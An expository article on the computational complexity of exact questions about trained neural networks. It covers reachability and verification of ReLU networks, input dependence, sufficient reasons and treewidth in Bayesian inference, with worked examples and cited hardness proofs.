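# Computational complexity of exact reasoning about dependencies in trained neural networks

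## Networks, dependencies and measures of computational difficulty

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, such as sorting images or predicting text, and the weights are then fixed. With the weights in hand, one can in principle ask exactly whether any input produces a certain output, whether a particular input ever affects the output, how large its effect is, and which internal units carry that effect. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time needed to solve them, gives fairly precise answers about how hard these questions are. Most are hard in the worst case. How much this matters for networks that people have actually trained is a separate question,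 and much of the subject depends on the answer.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the theory concerns ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), so positive values stay the same and negative ones become zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Units in the last layer output z itself. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) counts the last layer too, so its 2-layer networks have one hidden layer.

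Here is an example from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes. It has two inputs, three hidden units and no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- output y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The network computes the larger of its two inputs, because h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂ and h₁ adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. For the input (3, 2), the hidden units give 1, 2 and 0, so y = 3. For (4, 9), they give 0, 9 and 0, so y = 9.

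A unit is on where its z is positive and off elsewhere. The activation pattern for an input records which units are on. At (3, 2) the pattern is on, on, off. A small change to either input does not change the pattern, and while the pattern holds, the network's formula simplifies to (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one pattern, and this network has four.

| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
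|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0 | on, on, off | x₁ |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ < 0 | on, off, on | x₁ |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₂ > 0 | off, on, off | x₂ |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₂ < 0 | off, off, on | x₂ |

The table lists only four of the eight conceivable patterns for three units, because h₂ and h₃ are never both on, and they are both off only on the line x₂ = 0. These restrictions follow from the weights, but a large network can have far too many regions to check one at a time.

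### Wiring and dependence

A network's computation graph describes which units feed which others. In a densely wired network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. With three hidden layers of 100 units each, a million paths connect each input to each output. So the graph alone can't rule out any input influencing any output.

The dependency graph contains only the influences that exist once the weights are taken into account, and it is not given with the network. Within one linear region, the output depends on an input if its rate of change with respect to that input is nonzero. This rate is found by multiplying the weights along each path from the input whose units are all on, then adding the products. In the example, when x₁ > x₂ > 0, input x₂ has two such paths, one through h₁ with product −1 and one through h₂ with product +1. These cancel, so changing x₂ within the region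 changes two hidden units but not the output. Where x₁ < x₂, the output does not depend on x₁ because no such path exists. The weights from x₁ into h₂ and h₃ are zero, and h₁ is off.

Over all inputs, this network depends on both x₁ and x₂. From (3, 2), raising x₂ to 2.5 does not change the output, but raising it to 5 makes the output 5. A slope of zero in one region applies only to that region, so any claim that the output does not depend on a variable needs a specified range of inputs.

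Bollig then keeps the same wiring but uses less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 0.2, −0.1 and 1.13, and remarks that it is now less clear what the network computes. It gives 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so it is roughly a maximum again. With all three units on, the contributions of the paths from x₂ are 0.048, 0.949 and −0.999, which no longer cancel exactly but sum to about −0.002. An exact dependency graph therefore has to keep an edge from x₂ even in this region, although for most purposes one could drop it. Whether an input matters and how much it matters are thus different questions, and they also differ in computational difficulty.

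The slopes at one given input are quick to compute, even with a million paths, because one can multiply the weights layer by layer instead of path by path. Questions about whether any or every input in a set has a given property are harder.

### From P to #P

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the instance. For a question about a network, the instance includes all the weights and biases written in binary. Running a network on one input is in P.

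NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which is an instance of the Clique problem. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group.

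Networks have problems like this too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied ReLU networks that take 0/1 inputs and return a yes-or-no decision. Among other questions, they asked whether changing at most k of the inputs can reverse the decision. A changed input that reverses it is a short proof, so the question is in NP. They showed that it is also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, including Clique. For networks without hidden layers, the question is in P, because the decision depends on a single weighted sum and it is enough to flip the up to k inputs that push the sum furthest toward the opposite decision.

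The class coNP contains the problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is deciding whether fixing a few inputs at their present values forces the network's decision, whatever the other inputs are. Inputs that do this form a sufficient reason. One counterexample refutes the claim, but confirming it seems to require checking all the ways of filling in the other inputs. Barceló and colleagues found this check coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

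Determining whether *some* set of at most k inputs forces the decision is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The question has the form "there is a set such that, for every completion, ...". Even checking a given set is coNP-complete. Higher levels of the hierarchy add further alternations of "there is" and "for every".

#P is a class of counting problems. Its standard example for networks asks how many ways of filling in the unfixed inputs lead to a "yes". Counting can be hard where deciding is easy: Barceló and colleagues list this count as #P-complete even for networks with no hidden layer, whose other questions in their study are all in P. It is also very general. Toda proved that the entire polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts, so a fast way of counting would make every class in the last few paragraphs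 easy.

If P equalled NP, then coNP and every level of the polynomial hierarchy would equal P too, though exact counting might still be hard. As of early December 2026, no public proof settles whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP but disagree about how far off a proof is. Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, does not expect to live to see one "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported feeling for the first time that one "is not far". Aaronson was responding to a run of AI proofs, including one of VP ≠ VNP. That theorem shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a #P-complete function of a matrix. Fortnow does not think the result brings P versus NP within reach, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

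### Parameters, and the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hard problems include both those that are hard in every respect and those that are hard only when one particular quantity is large. Parameterized complexity describes how the running time depends on such a quantity, k.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. Vertex Cover asks for at most k vertices that touch every edge. At least one end of each edge must be in the set, so an algorithm can pick an untouched edge, try each end, and repeat. After k rounds there are at most 2^k branches, and the total time is 2^k times a polynomial in the number of vertices n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if it can be solved in time bounded by some function of k times a fixed polynomial in n. For Clique, the obvious method tries all groups of k vertices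 and takes about n^k steps. This is polynomial for each fixed k, which puts Clique in the class XP, but the exponent grows with k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the first method needs about a million steps and the second about 10^30.

Clique is the standard complete problem for W[1], the first level of the W-hierarchy, whose complete problems are in XP but presumably not in FPT. Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them, is complete for W[2]. The levels are defined using Boolean circuits. Roughly, W[t] covers questions about whether a circuit accepts some input with exactly k ones, where no path through the circuit meets more than t gates with many incoming wires. W[1]-hardness is evidence against an FPT algorithm, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time one. It rests on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger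 than P ≠ NP and also unproved.

For a quarter of a century, people relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to get actual running times out of hardness proofs. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each, and ETH states that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for it needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. ETH is false, because in October 2026 OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, produced an algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), apart from a polynomial factor (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

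In practical terms the improvement is tiny. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables and does not fall to n/2 until n reaches 2^256. The algorithm also gives nothing new for Travelling Salesman, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. But it refutes ETH, which a great many theorems assume. It is perhaps not surprising that ETH was refuted first. In a note drafted two years before, Bill Gasarch had pointed out that belief in P ≠ NP has support that ETH lacked, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) regrets that no comparable theorem supported ETH.

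A theorem's conclusion can still be true when its premise is false, and other hypotheses can replace the premise. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990 and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithm does not contradict this hypothesis, and many of the old lower bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

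The refutation affects only some of the results about neural networks. In a paper last revised seven weeks earlier, Froese and colleagues used ETH to argue that brute-force listing of linear regions is essentially the best possible method for several questions. That argument now needs a new premise. One candidate is Szeider's hypothesis about Clique on square grids. Molter explains that this hypothesis still rules out any algorithm for Clique whose exponent grows more slowly than the clique size k. The network bounds would follow from it, because the reduction in Froese and colleagues keeps the number of network inputs proportional to k. Their NP-hardness and W-hardness results did not use ETH and are unaffected.

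### Bayesian networks, where the graph comes first

The dependency structure is explicit in a Bayesian network, which is a directed graph whose nodes are random variables, with a table for each node that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For example, a burglary or an earthquake may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt a neighbour to call. The graph, which is drawn by hand or learned from data, has no arrow from the burglary to the call because the call depends on the burglary only through the alarm. A fully connected ReLU network has every possible arrow between neighbouring layers, so no missing arrows there provide comparable information about dependencies.

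Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the values of others, such as the chance of a burglary given a call. Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard even when the graph is known. The proof reduces 3-SAT to inference. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin toss, each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when the clause holds, and further nodes combine these into an output node that is true exactly when all the clauses hold. The output node has a positive probability of being true exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. For a formula with n variables, that probability times 2^n is the number of satisfying assignments, so exact inference is also #P-hard.

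Low treewidth makes inference tractable in many real cases. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is defined using tree decompositions, which cover the graph with overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must share some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. A tree has treewidth 1, a single cycle has 2, and a k-by-k grid has k. The treewidth of a Bayesian network is that of the graph obtained by linking any two parents of the same child and ignoring the direction of the arrows.

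With such an arrangement, an algorithm can work through the tree one bag at a time, keeping a table of all combinations of values within the current bag. With two-valued variables and width w, each table has 2^(w+1) entries, which is 2,048 at width 10 and about 2.5 × 10^30 at width 100. Inference is therefore fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth as the parameter.

Known results indicate, under assumptions, that no other property of the graph can guarantee efficient inference where treewidth is large. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, studied the undirected relatives of Bayesian networks. They showed that for any family of graphs of growing treewidth, one can choose the numbers so that inference takes longer than any polynomial in the treewidth. This assumes a somewhat strengthened form of P ≠ NP and a conjecture about grids inside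 graphs that Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, reached a similar conclusion for Bayesian networks proper, but their proof assumes ETH and so no longer has a true premise. For the closely related problem of assigning values to variables to satisfy a list of pairwise constraints, Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin showed in 2001 that bounded treewidth is necessary if FPT ≠ W[1], and that result is unaffected. Under the same assumption, Molter recovers a number of bounds for ordinary graph problems, such as that the exponential dependence on treewidth in Independent Set is essentially unavoidable, but does not recover the bound for Bayesian inference.

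These theorems concern the worst case over all probability tables on a fixed graph. Inference can still be trivial on a graph of very large treewidth, for example when the tables make every variable independent of its parents. This matters especially for ReLU networks, whose graphs often have large treewidth. Two fully connected adjacent layers of 100 units each already have treewidth 100, so if a dense network is easy to analyse, the reason must lie in its weights rather than its graph.

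### What worst-case hardness means for one trained network

NP-completeness for ReLU networks describes the difficulty of a problem over the class of ReLU networks as a whole. If P ≠ NP, every correct algorithm for the problem exceeds polynomial time on infinitely many of these networks, but the theorem does not determine whether a particular trained network is one of them. Complexity in this sense is defined only for families of networks that grow without limit. For a single network and one yes-or-no question, there is one answer, and a program that prints it runs instantly, although finding that program is difficult.

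A hardness proof encodes a formula or a graph in a network's weights, so that answering the question about the network also solves the original problem. Training is not designed to produce such weights, and it is quite possible that trained networks are much easier to reason about. Proving that typical trained networks are easy, or that they are hard, would require a mathematical description of what training typically produces, and nobody has a good one.

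Other NP-complete problems give some reason for hope. Fortnow remarks that P ≠ NP could coexist with satisfiability solvers and neural nets "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". He also notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with input size, and for a network of a given size the constant factors may matter more.

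If P ≠ NP, the hardness results rule out a method that takes any ReLU network, always answers an NP-hard question about it correctly, and always finishes in polynomial time, so every tool must give up at least one of these properties. Verification, for example, is the task of deciding whether every input in a given set produces an output in a permitted set. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. A verifier that is both sound and complete cannot always finish in polynomial time, and a sound verifier that does must sometimes return no answer. A tool can also accept only networks of a restricted kind, for which the worst case can be completely different, as it was for the minimum-change question once the hidden layers were removed.

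## Deciding whether a network can produce a given output

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a network can produce an output of a specified kind. An instance consists of a network, a list of linear inequalities that its inputs must satisfy, and another list for its outputs. The answer is yes if at least one permitted input gives a permitted output. For the example network that computes the larger of its two inputs, y can be 0.8 or more when neither input is negative and the two add up to at most 1, because the input (0.8, 0.2) gives y = 0.8.

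Verification is the complement of reachability. Verifying that y stays below 0.8 on these inputs means showing that no permitted input gives y ≥ 0.8. Here (0.8, 0.2) is a counterexample. If a safe output must satisfy several inequalities, one can check separately whether the network can violate each one.

Some specifications also contain "or" and "not", such as a requirement that the output lie either below 0.25 or above 0.5. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any such combination of linear conditions into a question about whether one output of a slightly larger network can be at least 0. For example, extra units can encode the condition that a and b are both at least 0 by computing −max(0, −a) − max(0, −b), which equals 0 when the condition holds and is negative otherwise. The number of extra units is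 proportional to the length of the specification, so the question about a single output is nearly as general as the question about combined conditions.

### Guessing the activation pattern

For ReLU networks, reachability is in NP. The clearest proof comes from Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, who use an activation pattern as the short proof of a "yes" answer:

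1. Guess whether each ReLU unit is on or off. This takes one bit per unit.
2. Replace each unit with linear constraints. If z is the unit's weighted sum and h is its output, a unit guessed to be on gives z ≥ 0 and h = z, and a unit guessed to be off gives z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
3. Add the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and look for numbers that satisfy everything at once.

The last step is to solve a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables. This takes polynomial time. Any solution contains a permitted input that gives a permitted output. Conversely, if such an input exists, guessing its activation pattern produces a linear program with a solution.

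In the example, guessing on, on, off gives the constraints x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0 and makes the output x₁. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0.8 leaves solutions such as (0.8, 0.2). Guessing off, off, on requires x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 0. The only non-negative input that satisfies this is (0, 0), where the output is 0, so this guess fails.

If the question is instead whether y can reach 1.2, all eight guesses fail, so the answer is no. Trying every guess is easy with three units, but a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and no known method gives a short proof, for every such network, that all the guesses fail. Reachability is in NP, and verification is in coNP.

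The only guesses in the proof are about ReLU units. Bollig points out that if every unit outputs its weighted sum, reachability is a single linear program. A network with 20 ReLU units requires solving about a million linear programs, however many inputs and purely linear units it has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is in P for any fixed number of ReLU units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues had already stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early program for verifying ReLU networks. To show that the problem is in NP, they proposed guessing the input itself, running the network on it and checking the output. Running the network takes polynomial time in the length of the input, but the input consists of real numbers, which can have any number of digits. They gave no bound on how many digits a suitable input needs, and such a bound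 needs proof. For example, the real solutions of x² = 2 can't be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal.

The proof by Sälzer and Lange avoids this problem because an activation pattern has a fixed length. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing bound on the input's length. Once the pattern is fixed, a suitable input is part of a solution to a linear program with rational coefficients. By a standard theorem, if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So a short enough input always exists when the answer is yes, which fills the gap in the original guess-and-check proof and confirms its conclusion about Reluplex's problem.

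The journal version also extends the result to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. One guesses which piece each unit is using, rather than whether the unit is on or off.

### Encoding a formula in a network

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that reachability is NP-hard. Each input stands for a variable of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network counts the satisfied clauses. The difficulty is that inputs can also take values in between, and linear inequalities can't restrict an input to only the two values 0 and 1.

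The Reluplex paper tried to detect intermediate values with the quantity max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. This quantity was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that it does so for every x from 0 to 1. The mistake would make every formula appear satisfiable, because setting every input to 1/2 makes every clause in the construction count as satisfied. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the hardness proof differently in a later version of their paper.

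A more recent encoding builds the penalty for intermediate values into the clauses themselves. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses one hidden layer with four ReLU units per clause. A literal is a variable or its negation. Its value is x for a variable and 1 − x for a negated one, so a true literal has value 1 and a false one has value 0. Each clause with literal values a, b and c gets:

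- three literal units, max(0, a − 1/2), max(0, b − 1/2) and max(0, c − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3
- one overflow unit, max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1.

The network's output is the sum over all clauses. For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the contributions are as follows.

| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
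| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Each true literal adds 1/3, and the overflow unit subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first. So a clause contributes 1/3 if any of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. Setting everything to one half, which made the Reluplex construction fail, now gives a negative total.

Let m be the number of clauses and u the smallest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment leaves false. Soltanalian proved that the network's maximum, over all inputs between 0 and 1, is exactly (m − u)/3. Some assignment leaves only u clauses false, so the output can reach this value. To see that no intermediate input does better, round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going up, and consider one clause at a time:

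- If the clause is false after rounding, all three literal values were at most 1/2. The literal units therefore output 0, and the overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause contributes at most 0.
- In any clause, a literal of value a contributes at most a/3 through its own unit. The three literal units therefore contribute at most (a + b + c)/3. The overflow unit subtracts at least (a + b + c)/3 − 1/3, which leaves at most 1/3.

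The output is therefore at most a third of the number of clauses that are true after rounding, and that number is at most m − u.

A formula is satisfiable exactly when u = 0. So inputs between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least m/3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Writing down the network takes polynomial time, so reachability is NP-hard. It is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. Verification is coNP-complete for the same reason.

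For example, three variables can be negated in eight ways, which gives eight possible clauses. The formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Here m = 8 and u = 1, so the network's maximum is 7/3. Replacing (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) with a second copy of (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) makes the formula satisfiable, because setting all three variables to false then satisfies every clause. The maximum becomes 8/3.

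Both networks have 32 ReLU units and the same computation graph. They differ only in one weight and one bias in each of two units, a literal unit and an overflow unit. But only the second network can output 2.5, so the graph alone doesn't determine whether a network can produce a given output.

Testing the second network on random inputs would probably not settle the question quickly either. The bounds above imply that the output can reach 2.5 only where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at most 1/16, a region that fills less than 1/24,000 of the cube of possible inputs. With n variables and a single satisfying assignment, only 2^−n of the cube rounds to that assignment.

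The encoding also shows that the problem is hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. For the corresponding networks, it is therefore NP-hard to tell whether the maximum is m/3 or at least 10% lower. Soltanalian uses this wide gap to show that the problem stays hard under small random changes to the weights.

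The hard networks can be very simple. Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability remains NP-hard under each of these restrictions:

- The network has one hidden layer and one output, and each constraint only bounds a single input or output.
- No unit has more than two incoming connections with nonzero weights.
- All weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Any positive and negative rational numbers will do, so −1, 0 and 1 are enough.

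They remark that networks used in practice easily meet these conditions. This rules out some simple explanations of the difficulty, such as great depth or finely tuned weights. However, a trained network can meet all the conditions and still be easy to verify. The hard networks also need more inputs as the number of variables in the formula grows, because each variable takes up at least one input.

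### Smooth activations

The method of guessing a linear piece for each unit fails for the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), and for tanh, because their graphs contain no linear pieces. For these activations, it is not known whether any algorithm always gives an exact answer, however long it takes.

This question is closely related to one that Tarski raised in the 1950s. He had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers is true, and he asked whether one exists when statements may also contain the exponential function. Bollig's notes still list this problem as open in April 2026. Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if one exists for verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1).

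One direction of the proof is straightforward because y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and one can rewrite tanh and NLReLU similarly. A verification question then becomes a statement about real numbers and exponentials, which Tarski's hypothetical algorithm could decide.

In the other direction, one has to express multiplication and exponentials with activation functions and linear constraints alone. The first step is to construct the natural logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, it is

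ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

Constraints can express the inverse functions by requiring x to be the output of a sigmoid unit and then using that unit's input. With logarithms, c = a·b for positive numbers becomes ln c = ln a + ln b, and y = e^x becomes x = ln y.

Verification only involves deciding whether certain numbers exist, while Tarski's problem covers statements with any sequence of "for every" and "there is". Isac and colleagues handle this difference with a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, which implies that deciding "there is" statements is enough to solve Tarski's problem, provided the statements may use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)).

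The proof that a verification algorithm would answer Tarski's problem needs networks with NLReLU units. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, the proof shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would give a verification algorithm. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

The obstacle concerns exact answers. On a bounded range of inputs, a program can calculate the maximum of a sigmoid network to any number of decimal places. Enough decimal places will show whether the maximum is above or below the threshold in the specification, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case the calculation never gives an answer. Isac and colleagues cite another result showing that reachability is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks if a small error ε in the output is allowed. Real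 hardware rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, which changes the complexity again.

### Specifications with two alternating quantifiers

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some input has a given property, and verification is the problem of deciding whether every input has it. Some specifications combine "for every" and "there is" quantifiers. Bollig contrasts two properties of a network with two inputs and two outputs. The network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This takes one block of "for every" quantifiers, and a single pair of different inputs with equal outputs refutes it. The network is surjective if, for every output, there is an input that produces it. Refuting this requires naming an output and showing that no input produces it, and the second step is itself a verification problem.

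Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a general rule for such cases. For a network with piecewise linear activations, a formula using only linear conditions can relate the inputs to the values of all the units, and its length is proportional to the network's size. The internal units add no quantifier alternations because the inputs determine their values. A specification therefore becomes a statement of linear real arithmetic with the same quantifier pattern as the original property. Sontag (1985) proved that deciding such statements with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy.

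Properties of the form "there is ... such that for every ..." are therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, and those of the form "for every ... there is ..." are in Π₂ᵖ. This rule gives only an upper limit on difficulty, because a particular property may be easier than its form suggests. Proving that a property is as hard as any problem in the class takes a separate argument, and for several natural properties nobody has found one. The table gives part of Wurm's classification.

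| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can a permitted input give a permitted output? | some input | NP-complete |
| Does every permitted input give a permitted output? | every input | coNP-complete |
| Can values from a finite list, placed in certain input positions, force one class whatever the other inputs are? | some values, every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can arbitrary real values in those positions do so? | some values, every input | in Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open |
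| Does every input have a small change that alters its class? | every input, some change | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Can some small error in the weights, with some input, give a certain output? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The questions about forcing a class concern backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. The version with a finite list is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so no polynomial-time procedure can solve it by repeatedly calling a verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level.

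Alternation can also come from the task the network was trained for. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, considered networks trained to solve 3-SAT. Such a network is unlikely to be right every time, so one might require only that for every formula it accepts, there is a satisfying assignment. The network may still wrongly reject some satisfiable formulas. Sirri proved that checking this weaker guarantee is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and conjectured that the same holds for networks trained on other NP-complete problems.

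The last question in the table has no alternating quantifiers, but its complexity class, ∃ℝ, is thought to be larger than NP. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. In ordinary verification the weights are known constants, so the constraints are linear once the activation pattern is fixed. When the weights are also unknown, the constraints contain products of two unknowns, because a weight multiplies the output of another unit. Wurm showed that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit outputs its weighted sum and the permitted errors in the weights are very small. The proof requires some weights to be shared between two connections. If the weights are known, a linear program solves the problem for the same networks.

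## Deciding whether an output depends on an input

An output depends on an input if changing that input can change the output. The literature calls the question local if it is about a single decision, such as a bank's rejection of one applicant, and global if it is about the network's behaviour on all possible applicants. For networks with hidden layers, the global question is often easier than the local one, even though it covers more cases. Most of the results are for 0/1 inputs and a yes-or-no output, and they sometimes change when the inputs are real-valued.

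### A single threshold unit

A threshold unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value, and 0 otherwise. It is a complete network with no hidden layers. Take four inputs a, b, c and d, a whole number T, and a unit that outputs 1 when

2(3a + 5b + 9c) + d ≥ 2T + 1.

Let s = 3a + 5b + 9c. If s is at least T + 1, the left side is at least 2T + 2, so the output is 1 whatever d is. If s is at most T − 1, the left side is at most 2T − 1, so the output is 0 whatever d is. The output depends on d only when s = T, which is possible exactly when some subset of {3, 5, 9} adds up to T.

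The possible weighted sums of a, b and c are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. With T = 14, d decides the output when b and c are 1 and a is 0. With T = 13, d never affects the output, although its weight is still 1.

The other weights are also poor guides to how inputs affect the output. With T = 13, the unit outputs 1 exactly when b and c are both 1, so a never matters either, despite its weight of 6. With T = 14, the unit outputs 1 exactly when b and c are both 1 and at least one of a and d is 1. Inputs a and d are then interchangeable, although one has six times the weight of the other.

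One can list all the sums of three numbers, but n numbers have up to 2^n sums. Deciding whether any subset of a list of positive integers adds up to a given target is the Subset Sum problem, which is NP-complete. Replacing 3, 5 and 9 with the integers on the list turns any Subset Sum problem into a question about whether d matters. Two sets of input values that differ only in d and give different outputs are a short proof that d matters. Deciding that an input never matters is therefore coNP-complete, even without hidden layers. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves this with essentially the same unit. The proof needs integers with many digits, and the problem is easy when the weights are small integers.

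The proof also requires gaps between the possible sums. If a, b and c can take any value from 0 to 1, then s takes every value from 0 to 17, and d matters for T = 13 as well. Comparing T with the two extremes is then enough to decide whether d matters. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found the same contrast in a larger class of models, which apply a smooth curve to each input and add up the results. For these models, deciding whether an input never matters is coNP-complete on discrete inputs and takes polynomial time on continuous ones. If small neural networks replace the curves, the problem is coNP-complete on continuous inputs too.

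A threshold unit is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Bassan and colleagues state in an appendix to their 2024 paper that the hardness proofs for threshold units carry over to continuous inputs, but this appears to be wrong for deciding whether an output depends on an input.

### Reasons for one decision

A sufficient reason, as before, is a set of inputs whose present values force the decision. Adding more inputs to a sufficient reason always gives another one, so the informative ones are minimal, meaning that every input in them is needed. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use the minimal reasons to classify the inputs to a decision:

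- An input is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient reason.
- It is relevant if it belongs to at least one.
- It is redundant, or irrelevant, if it belongs to none.

An input's status can differ between decisions, as the unit with T = 14 shows. Each row of the table is a setting, which gives every input a value.

| a, b, c, d | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Input d |
|---|---|---|---|
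| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {b, c, d} | necessary |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} | relevant, not necessary |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | {a, b, c} | redundant |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {b}, {c} and {a, d} | relevant, not necessary |

In the last row no input is necessary, because changing any one of them leaves the output at 0. All four are still relevant.

Necessity is easy to check because an input is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision. Every sufficient reason must include such an input. If changing an input alone can't reverse the decision, the other inputs together are a sufficient reason, and removing unneeded inputs from that set gives a minimal reason without it. Checking a 0/1 input therefore takes two runs of the network, one on the original setting and one with that input flipped. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025)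 points out that this works for any model that is quick to run, as long as the input has few possible values.

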